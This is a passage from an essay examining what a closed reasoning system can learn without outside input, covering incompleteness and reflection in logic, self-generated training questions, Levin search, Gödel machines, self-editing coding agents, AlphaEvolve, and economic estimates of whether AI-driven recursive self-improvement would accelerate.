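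TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that Silver and Sutton date the start of the era of experience to AlphaProof, which learned by interacting with Lean, a formal proving system. Their idea of experience therefore covers both proof checking and measurements of the world. With unlimited computation, a learner could work out for itself Lean's verdicts on all of the more than 100 million proof steps AlphaProof generated, but it would still have to measure a patient's heart rate. A learner with limited computation can gain from both, but only the heart rate is outside the deductive closure of what it already knows.

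### Axioms that the present ones leave open

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system with a certain amount of arithmetic contains statements that can be neither proved nor disproved within it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). Gödel constructed his example to prove the theorem, but another well-known example, the continuum hypothesis, came from ordinary mathematics.

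Two sets have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. By this test there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number pairs with its double. Georg Cantor showed in 1874 that no such pairing exists between the whole numbers and the real numbers, so there are more real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that no infinite set of real numbers has a size between these two. David Hilbert put it first on his list of open problems.

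If the standard axioms of set theory, ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice), are consistent, they can neither prove nor disprove the continuum hypothesis. Any statement proved from the axioms is true in every structure that satisfies them. The axioms therefore can't disprove the hypothesis if it is true in one such structure, and can't prove it if it is false in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis* describes how, in 1938, Gödel found a structure where the hypothesis is true and, in 1963, Paul Cohen found one where it is false.

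Nobody can check the continuum hypothesis by observation. Cohen and other pluralists think the question has no single answer, and that mathematicians may take either the hypothesis or its negation as an axiom. If they are right, there is no missing fact for a system to find. Gödel thought the question has an answer and that the present axioms, ZFC, are too weak to give it. He proposed adding large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain very large infinite sets exist. Over the next thirty years these axioms settled many other questions that ZFC leaves open, but logicians proved that the standard large cardinal axioms cannot settle the continuum hypothesis.

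A program can easily produce new axioms by listing every sentence in its language. The difficulty is having a reason to accept one, which the hash learner also lacked. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (Walsh, 2021) discusses Penelope Maddy's maxim to prefer axioms that increase a theory's power to reproduce other theories within itself. A program could not simply apply this maxim as a rule, because for some sentences, adding either the sentence or its negation increases that power, and adding both would produce a contradiction.

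This happens only with contrived sentences. The axioms that set theorists propose for their own reasons fall into a single order of strength, and the stronger ones do not contradict each other about arithmetic. That agreement is some evidence that the choice is not arbitrary. But nobody has defined precisely which axioms count as natural, so a program following the maxim would still need a person, or a learned sense of what mathematicians find natural, to exclude the contrived cases.

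### Trusting the axioms one already has

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Someone who relies on Peano arithmetic presumably believes that it never proves a contradiction, so they have a reason to accept a statement that its axioms don't imply. If they add that statement as an axiom, they get a stronger system, which cannot prove its own consistency either.

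In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing studied how far one can get by repeating this step. T₀ is Peano arithmetic, T₁ is T₀ plus the statement that T₀ is consistent, T₂ is T₁ plus the statement that T₁ is consistent, and so on. T_ω combines all these finite stages, and T_(ω+1) adds the statement that T_ω is consistent. The labels ω and ω + 1 are ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers.

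A program can make these additions itself if it has a rule that tells it to trust whatever it has accepted so far. It can then prove things outside the closure of its first axioms without new data. This only partly weakens the ceiling argument, because everything that a program with one fixed rule will ever prove is the output of a single formal system, and Gödel's theorems apply to that system too.

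Turing proved a theorem that seems to offer a way around this limit. It covers statements that every whole number has some property a program can check, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Every true statement of this form has a proof at stage ω + 1 if one describes the sequence of theories in a suitable way.

The catch is in how the axioms are described. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a trick that works even at the first stage. A list of axioms is described as "the axioms of Peano arithmetic, plus 0 = 1 if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample". If the conjecture is true, this is exactly the ordinary list. If it is false, the list contains 0 = 1 and is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove that if the list is consistent, the conjecture is true.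 But nobody can tell that the list is the ordinary one without first knowing that the conjecture is true.

Walsh quotes Turing's verdict that the completeness theorem is "of no value", because anyone who uses it to prove Fermat's last theorem has to assume that theorem when choosing the description. Turing also noted that each intuitive step in his method amounts to judging that some statement about numbers is true.

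Turing's logics used local reflection, a principle stronger than consistency that adds the axiom "if T proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. Turing conjectured that repeating a step of this kind would eventually yield every truth of arithmetic, but Solomon Feferman disproved this in 1962. If T proves φ, the new axiom adds nothing. If T does not prove φ, then the statement "no number encodes a proof of φ in T" is true, has Goldbach's form, and already implies the axiom. Local reflection therefore never goes beyond the starting axioms plus all true statements of that form, and these do not imply all the other truths of arithmetic.

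Feferman replaced local reflection with uniform reflection, which covers all numbers in a single axiom: for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x). A theory may prove each of φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on without proving that φ holds for every number. Adding the uniform axiom lets it prove the general statement if it can prove that every case is provable. Repeating this extension along suitable ordinals yields every true statement of arithmetic.

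In *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024), Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger worked out how many steps this takes. If a claim of the form "for every number there is a larger one such that …" is true, ω + 1 steps are enough to prove it. The claim that there are infinitely many twin primes has this form. For some true claims of this form, ω steps are not enough. These counts assume that somebody has chosen the right description of the steps, and recognising a right one is at least as hard as recognising that the statement is true. Feferman also showed that there are single paths along which uniform reflection yields all the truths of arithmetic. Walsh notes that identifying such a path is harder than identifying those truths.

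The system could be required to justify its own path by taking a step only after proving at an earlier stage that the ordering of the steps is sound. Logicians call this later condition autonomy, and the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinal logics* (1998) covers it. In the 1960s Feferman and Kurt Schütte independently calculated that, under this condition, theories that avoid circular definitions of sets can be extended very far but stop at a particular ordinal, Γ₀.

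Reflection adds axioms that a system could not already prove, and a system that assumes its own reasoning is sound can add the early ones without outside help. To get much further, it needs judgements that it can't derive from its earlier stages. These additions don't help with the continuum hypothesis. Gödel's and Cohen's constructions change which sets exist but not which statements about whole numbers are true, so even a system given every truth of arithmetic could not settle the hypothesis.

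### Definitions

Adding a definition to a theory gives it a new word but doesn't let it prove anything in the old vocabulary that it couldn't prove before. Logicians call an extension with this limit conservative.

As a test for proof programs, John McCarthy asked in 1964 whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover an 8 × 8 chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed. A program that knows only which squares are neighbours has to work through a huge number of partial arrangements. The search is unnecessary once a square is defined as even if its row and column numbers, counted from one of the missing corners, add up to an even number. Every domino covers one even square and one odd one. Both missing corners are even, so 30 even squares and 32 odd ones remain, and no arrangement can work.

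The word "even" abbreviates something the program could already express, so the program could remove the word from any proof. But proofs that use the definition are much easier to find. As with the pigeonhole principle, the shortest resolution proofs grow exponentially, in this case with the size of the board. Short proofs exist if the program may also name combinations of old statements, although these names don't let it prove anything new about dominoes.

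Not all conservative extensions are abbreviations. The theory ACA₀ adds sets of numbers to Peano arithmetic, including one set for each property expressible in arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic does not prove some statement about numbers, then the statement is false in some structure that satisfies the axioms of Peano arithmetic. Adding the definable sets to that structure gives a structure that satisfies ACA₀ and has the same numbers, so the statement is still false there and ACA₀ does not prove it either.

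Logicians have benefited from this extension in practice. Feferman's proof of his 1962 theorem was so difficult that few people know it. Pakhomov and colleagues give a simple proof that passes through ACA₀ and returns to arithmetic by a version of the argument above. Their proof depends on a result that was not available to Feferman.

A program could list every possible definition in order of length, so a closed system can find definitions, though doing so takes a lot of searching. Definitions fit awkwardly into a distinction that the philosopher Margaret Boden drew in *The Creative Mind* (1990). She held that people think within conceptual spaces structured by rules, like those of chess or a style of music. She distinguished exploratory creativity, which finds things that the rules allow but nobody had noticed, from transformational creativity, which changes a rule and so allows ideas that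 were previously impossible. One of her examples of the latter is geometry without Euclid's axiom about parallel lines.

On this account, AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess moves are exploratory, and adopting a new axiom of set theory is transformational. Defining an even square is exploratory in that it does not change what can be proved, but it can let a program with a limited budget solve problems it could not solve before. In 2006 the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued that transformation is exploration of a larger space, whose members are sets of rules. A program can search that space, so changing the rules does not by itself require outside input. Whether the new rules are true or worth having is a separate question.

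### Questions

A program can generate any number of questions, but finding ones that are useful to practise on is hard. Self-Instruct, an early method for language models, produced about 52,000 instructions from 175 that people had written. The Self-Instruct paper reports that training on them raised the model's score on a standard test of following instructions by 33 percentage points.

In 2025 Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma applied the idea to formal proof. In their Self-play Theorem Prover (STP), one language model acts as both a conjecturer, which writes new statements in Lean, and a prover, which tries to prove them. Training rewards the conjecturer for statements that the prover only rarely proves, so the conjectures get harder as the prover improves. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in LeanWorkbook, a large collection of problems translated into Lean. The best earlier method, which trained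 only on its own successful proofs of existing statements, proved 13.2%. STP still depends on people's work, because each conjecture starts from an existing theorem and the training keeps the conjectures close to the problems that people have collected.

Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues released a few months later, uses no collection of problems. A model writes short Python programs, and an interpreter runs them. Suppose a program doubles a number and adds 1, so that an input of 3 gives 7. The model can turn this into three questions:

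- Given the program and the 3, what is the output?
- Given the program and the 7, what input would produce it?
- Given several pairs of inputs and outputs, what is the program?

The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always fails, so a question that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns the proposer 0.75.

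The researchers supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. After training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model scored on average about 15 percentage points higher on maths tests, although none of its practice questions were maths problems of that kind. This is good evidence that a system can write its own exercises. But "zero data" describes only the last stage of training. The Qwen model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code, and people had chosen the three types of question and the reward.

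The loop that Wang and colleagues studied in 2026, which treats the solver's majority answer as correct, also drops the interpreter. SPICE, which Bo Liu and colleagues published in late 2025, instead gives the proposer documents from a large collection and has it write questions about them. Only SPICE's questions can contain facts that the model did not already have. Liu and colleagues report gains of about 9% in maths and 10% in general reasoning.

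Finding questions, then, is a matter of search cost. But these systems have so far been shown to choose only questions that are good practice for the solver, while mathematicians also choose questions because people want to know the answers. AlphaProof's variants were useful practice, but they all served a target that people had picked.

### Deciding which theorems matter

The axioms of arithmetic imply that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 1 = 3, and infinitely many other statements that nobody needs to write down. A system can't separate these from the theorems worth having by derivation unless someone first specifies what makes a theorem worth having.

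Once someone has fixed a standard, a program can apply it by calculation, for example by ranking lemmas by how much they shorten the other proofs in a library. Turing suggested ranking theorems by depth, where a deeper theorem needs a larger ordinal in his sequences of theories, though he added that this "presupposes more than is justified". Feferman's theorem confirmed his doubt by showing that a contrived description can make any truth of arithmetic provable within a sequence of limited length, so the smallest ordinal that works does not measure depth. Pakhomov and colleagues note that the measure does work with natural ways of describing ordinals, but choosing those takes judgement, because nobody has managed to define which ones are natural.

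The importance of a theorem also changes with facts outside mathematics. In 1940 G. H. Hardy took comfort that nobody had found a warlike use for number theory, his subject. Since the late 1970s, encryption based on the difficulty of factoring has made some of it very important to governments and banks. The theorems were the same, and nobody could have derived from them that people would build the internet.

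In Silver and Sutton's scheme, people set a high-level objective that represents their goals, and a lower-level reward selects and combines measurable signals to serve it. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, an essay on a personal blog, objects that they don't explain how this would work, including which observations should count as rewards and which should take priority when two conflict.

Language models have probably learned a great deal of human taste from their training text, so nobody has to tell them again that the Riemann hypothesis matters more than the millionth digit of π. That taste may be enough for a long time, but it is still outside input, which the model received before the loop started. A system could also adopt some other standard at random, but nobody would have a reason to care about the result, just as with a random belief about the mug.

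### What reasoning alone can add

Two lines of research draw nearly opposite conclusions about a system that gets no further input. Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*, argue that language models only interpolate between the examples in their training data. They place a task beyond a model's horizon if any one of three things is true:

1. It needs an output outside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the region one would get by stretching a rubber sheet around them.
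2. It needs causal reasoning that the statistics of the training text do not contain.
3. It needs information newer than the training data.

Their evidence comes from a circuit in which diodes limit the voltage. They measured the circuit and had a language model write scripts to generate the same data, once from basic parameters and once from the full experimental procedure. The measured voltages and currents each have their own noise, so they miss the expected relation between voltage, current and resistance by about 0.006 ohms. The generated readings fit it to within 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, roughly a computer's rounding error. Even when given the full procedure, the model generated only voltages below 0.3 volts, too low for the diodes to limit them.

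Kimuya and colleagues are right about the readings. The noise in one sensor on one day is a contingent fact that even a physicist would have to measure. Kimuya and colleagues also show that invented data can be dangerous in practice, because it can look plausible until someone tests it against physics. The wrong voltage range is a different kind of error, because a better model might have avoided it by applying the well-known physics of diodes.

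Their general claim is much weaker. Randall Balestriero, Jérôme Pesenti and Yann LeCun showed in 2021 that when data have more than about a hundred dimensions, new examples almost never fall inside the convex hull of the old ones. A program that correctly labels a new photograph is therefore beyond the first condition. In 2026, AI systems also proved statements that had been open for decades, which counts against a general bar on novelty.

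The psychologist Tania Lombrozo studies what she calls learning by thinking, in which people gain insight by explaining, simulating, comparing or reasoning, without new observations. In an experiment she published with Joseph Williams in 2010, people studied pictures of eight robots from two groups. A rule about body shape sorted six of the eight correctly, and a less obvious rule about feet sorted all of them. People asked to explain why each robot belonged to its group found the rule about feet more often than people asked to describe the robots. Everyone saw the same pictures, so the extra learning came from explaining them. Lombrozo proposes that such gains occur because thinking puts information a learner already has into a form the learner can use.

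Language models show a similar effect in the Game of 24, where a player has to make 24 from four numbers using ordinary arithmetic. For example, 4, 9, 10 and 13 give (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Han and colleagues cite Tree-of-Thoughts, a method that has a model propose partial solutions, judge them and search among them. It raised the success rate from 4% to 74% without teaching the model any new arithmetic.

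Thinking can also do harm. A later study by Williams, Lombrozo and Bob Rehder found that when a pattern had exceptions, people who explained it were more likely to overgeneralise and learned more slowly. Han and colleagues cite work in which language models that tried to correct their own answers without outside feedback often failed to improve them and sometimes made them worse. They attribute this partly to the fact that the same model writes the answer and judges it. People, by contrast, continually check their ideas against what they see and what others tell them, so the benefits of thinking that psychologists have measured do not come from closed systems.

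## Whether cheaper search compounds into self-improvement

A system that stores a lemma or trains a better policy needs less computation to find later consequences. If the system is limited by the computation that search requires, it could use what it saves to look for further savings, and repeat the process. Whether this loop speeds up or dies out depends on how much computation each improvement saves compared with how much it takes to find the next one.

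### Running every program at once

Leonid Levin's universal search, published in 1973, seems at first to leave nothing to improve. The Computational Complexity blog post *Universal Search* (2003) explains it with factoring. The search lists all possible programs and gives the first program half of the computer's time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Whenever a program prints a possible factor, the search checks it by division, and it stops when one is right.

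If the fastest factoring program is number i on the list, it gets 1/2^i of the time. The whole search therefore takes at most about 2^i times as long as that program would take by itself, and nobody has to know which program it is. The factor 2^i does not depend on the length of the number being factored, so as the numbers get longer, the running time of the search grows no faster than that of the best program.

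The constant is impractically large because a useful program is extremely far down any list of all programs. A more generous schedule gives each program a share of the running time that halves with every bit of its length, but a five-character (40-bit) program still gets only about one part in a trillion. If that program needed one second, the search would need about 35,000 years. A hundred-character program would get one part in 10^240, and real factoring programs are much longer.

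Other methods reduce the slowdown factor but add a fixed running time that can be large. The same blog post mentions an algorithm by Marcus Hutter that is five times slower than the best program, plus a large fixed time. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes a method whose factor is barely above 1, but whose fixed time "may be huge". ECCC's *Reports tagged with Universal Search*, a listing from an online archive of complexity theory, includes a 2010 paper in which Luca Trevisan studied whether the slowdown has to grow exponentially with program length.

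Universal search also never benefits from practice, because it starts every problem with the same schedule. A policy is in effect a better schedule. If a language model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, the search takes roughly a thousand runs, whereas Levin's schedule might need 10^240. On this view, self-improvement means repeatedly lowering the constant factor in search time.

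### Proving that a rewrite helps

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that could rewrite any part of itself, including the part that does the searching. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, whatever is known about its environment, and its utility, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then works as follows:

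1. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites, along with attempts at proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now would give higher utility than leaving the code alone.
3. When it finds one, it carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it can keep searching for a better rewrite. A proof in the second step therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile, and Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck with a change that only looks good in the short run.

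The Gödel machine is close to the learner that the ceiling argument describes, since it changes itself only when its axioms imply that it should. Schmidhuber accepts that even with unlimited computation it would have to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove from its axioms. He also accepts that a real machine can't use improvements whose value it fails to prove within its time and memory, and it would reach this limit much sooner. It is easy to prove that one sorting method makes fewer comparisons than another, but the machine has to prove that switching methods raises its expected reward over its whole life, which is harder. Nobody knows how to prove anything like this for a change such as adding a layer to a neural network.

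Schmidhuber's searcher runs a version of Levin's search over programs that write proofs, rather than trying all proofs in order of length. This finds long but regular proofs sooner and also brings back the enormous constant. The machine could in principle reduce the constant by rewriting its searcher, but it would first have to prove that the rewrite helps, and it would have to find that proof with the unimproved searcher.

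Schmidhuber answers such worries by arguing that if an improvement has no proof, people can't do much about it either. But engineers constantly adopt improvements without proof, because they try them and see that they work.

### Testing instead of proving

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) kept the self-rewriting program but replaced the proof with a test. The program is a coding agent, meaning a language model plus ordinary code that lets it read and edit files and run commands. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature for itself, and edits its own code to add it. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

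The archive started with one simple agent. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software repairs, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system had given itself finer control over which lines of a file to view and replace, and had also started to make several attempts and have a model choose the best one. The changes also raised the SWE-bench score of a newer language model, which was not used in the run, from 19% to 59.5%.

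A test takes less work than a proof but is less reliable. An agent that can solve 40% of all tasks will often score from 34% to 46% on a sample of 60, so picking the best of many agents partly rewards luck. The Polyglot results show signs of this, since the best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that the researchers used during the run but 30.7% on the full set.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes. It progressed at first, but its gains soon tapered off. The only difference was whether the agent making the changes improved, so this is direct evidence for some compounding. It doesn't show that the loop speeds up. The researchers leave open whether a longer run would have kept making gains. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the language model inside the agent and the rules for choosing agents from the archive stayed fixed.

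Later systems change some of the fixed parts. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, which can also edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which considers how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This can matter because a poor agent may have good descendants. In Zhang's experiment, the ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored worse than their parents.

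### Discoveries that made computing cheaper

For search to improve itself, its discoveries must reduce the computation that search requires. Much of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies two 2 × 2 matrices with eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses seven, and applying it twice multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications instead of 64. In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, adapted from AlphaZero, reduced this to 47, but only for arithmetic on 0s and 1s. In 2023 DeepMind's AlphaDev found shorter routines for sorting very small lists, including one that sorts three items in 17 instructions instead of 18. Programmers added the routines to a widely used C++ library.

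Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a more general system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, other programs run and score the result, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next round. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications. Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems, and *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported further results.

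| Year | What AlphaEvolve worked on | Effect that Google reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity |
| 2025 | Splitting up large matrix multiplications in Gemini | 23% faster routine, 1% less training time |
| 2025 | Low-level instructions for a common neural network operation | Up to 32.5% faster |
| 2025 | An arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips | Removes unnecessary bits |
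| 2026 | Deciding what to keep in fast memory | Two days of work instead of months |
| 2026 | Spanner, Google's database | 20% less extra data written to storage |
| 2026 | Compiler strategies | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |

These are the company's own figures. The 1% cut in training time is the clearest case of a loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, but the loop is weak because halving the training time would take 69 successive cuts of 1%. Speeding up this routine further would probably save little. If making it 23% faster cut total training time by 1%, the routine took up only about 5% of training time, which is the most that removing it completely could save.

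People still choose the targets and set up the search. AlphaEvolve's users describe the problem and supply a starting program. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used it for mathematics spent many months learning to guide it towards valid solutions. Saving engineers' time may matter more than saving computation. Google says that optimising such routines used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

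Such discoveries continued in late 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Google uses AI to optimize quantum algorithms by up to 290 times*, teams of Gemini 4 agents reduced the computing resources some quantum algorithms need by up to that factor in November and checked the mathematics in Lean. A gain that large in AI training would transform the self-improvement loop, but AI training runs on ordinary chips, not quantum computers.

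### A simple model of compounding

Suppose each new gain takes ten times as much searching as the one before, because the system finds the easy improvements first. Suppose also that each gain multiplies the system's search efficiency by a fixed factor. If the factor is 2, each round needs ten times the search at twice the efficiency, so it takes five times as long as the one before. In the table, the first round takes one day.

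| Efficiency gain per round | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 days | 25 days | 125 days | 5,347 years |
| 10 times | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day |
| 20 times | 12 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours | 3 minutes |

With a factor of 20, any number of rounds would fit into two days. No physical system could complete unlimited rounds in that time, so a real loop would have to stop matching the last row at some point.

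The system in the first row improves in every round, and ten rounds of doubling would make it about a thousand times more efficient. Yet its progress nearly stops, because the next gain gets harder faster than the system gets better. PRODIGY's two- or threefold speed-up would put it near this row, and the utility problem means that even such gains can add overhead. The assumed tenfold increase is only illustrative, but AlphaProof's small returns to extra computation make it plausible that further gains soon require much more computation.

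Outside resources can hide the slowdown. If a laboratory gave the first system five times as much computation in every round, each round would again take one day. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) separates these cases by defining recursive gain as a system helping to produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources. Improvements can arrive faster even as each one takes more work, as long as enough people and computers work in parallel. A rising curve of AI progress is therefore not by itself evidence that the systems are improving themselves.

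### Measurements from 2026

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how efficiency compares with difficulty. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little computation it takes to train a system to a given level. They then ask how much faster new improvements arrive when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of researchers and the supply of computation held fixed. If improvements arrive more than 1% faster, the growth rate keeps rising by itself. At exactly 1%, growth is steady, as in the middle row of the table, and below 1% it slows.

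For example, suppose each 1% gain in efficiency makes improvements arrive 0.5% faster. When efficiency doubles, improvements arrive only 41% faster, so they don't keep pace with efficiency and the growth rate falls by 29%. Economists have found speedups well below 1% for each 1% gain in older industries, from farming to computer chips. AI adds another path, because better algorithms produce more capable models, which can help find better algorithms.

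The team estimated the strength of this path using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. On past data, making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, each roughly tripling every year. If one extra point makes research 15% more productive, algorithms then improve by about another 15%, which adds 6.5 × 0.15, or about one more point. A productivity gain of about 15% per point is therefore the threshold at which improvement sustains itself.

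In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 index points between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the evidence for any speed-up was inconclusive. That gives about 9% per point. At that rate, a one-point improvement would lead to a little over half a point more, then about a third of a point, and so on, for a total of only a little over two points, including the first. AI at that strength amplifies the work of researchers and computers, but the process still needs those inputs to keep growing.

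The estimate could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and they have almost no direct evidence for the quantity they most need. Reported gains for engineers also overstate the effect on research as a whole. But 9% is an average over a period in which the models were becoming more useful. If the entire fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the rate would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The team therefore does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

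Anthropic's reports seem to give mixed evidence. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The same month, it published an index that rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings.

The two findings are compatible. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest continued at its old speed, the total would go only about 35% faster. Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead, so the real effect could be larger, but the share of work that AI leads can rise substantially before the pace doubles. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point, that increasing AI participation in research does not demonstrate sustained improvement.

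### Limits on speed-up

Some limits on self-improvement are mathematically proven. A program that sorts by comparing items needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case to sort ten numbers, because it has to distinguish 3,628,800 orderings and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. Selection sort uses 45, so self-improvement can't make it much more than twice as good by this measure. Shmuel Winograd proved in 1971 that multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices takes at least seven multiplications, so Strassen's method, which uses seven, can't be improved by that measure. Deciding who wins from a given position in chess on an n × n board provably takes exponential time as the board grows.

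For most practical problems, nobody has proved a limit on efficiency close to what the best known method achieves. Large gains may therefore be possible, but the lack of a proof is no reason to expect them, and a system has to find them one at a time.

Even where no theorem sets a limit, particular improvements run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a routine that runs at 50% of the hardware's capacity, which can at most double in speed. They expect AI to help most with the parts of AI development that are easy to check and then to get stuck on the others, which would produce what they call growth spurts. In the simple model, suppose the first gain makes search 20 times as efficient and each later factor is a fifth smaller than the one before. The rounds get shorter until the fifth, which takes just under six hours. The tenth takes six days and the twelfth more than three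 months. Someone who measured the loop during the first five rounds would see it speed up and could easily expect that to continue.

Better algorithms can also need more hardware. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. In an extreme case, capability equals the available computation multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and computation. With 100 units of computation, capability then cannot exceed 10,000, however good the algorithms become.

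Hardware improves too, but chips take time to design, build and power. Google's chip for training AI, announced in April 2026, does 124% more work per watt than its predecessor, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google Cloud debuts new AI chips, tools for building agents*. Google says power is increasingly the main constraint on its largest systems. A 2.24-fold gain in work per watt each generation would not keep up with a tenfold rise in difficulty.

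Experiments take up much of the available computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. The result of a training run follows from the code, the data and the random choices, so a system could in principle work it out for itself. But nobody knows how to predict a large new network's performance with much less computation than it takes to train the network, or at least a smaller version of it. A system that became a thousand times faster at thinking of ideas would still have to wait for those runs, unless it also became better at choosing which ones to do.

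Experiments on the physical world are harder to shorten. A faster reasoner can design a better drug trial and may need fewer trials, but a trial that measures five-year survival still takes at least five years.
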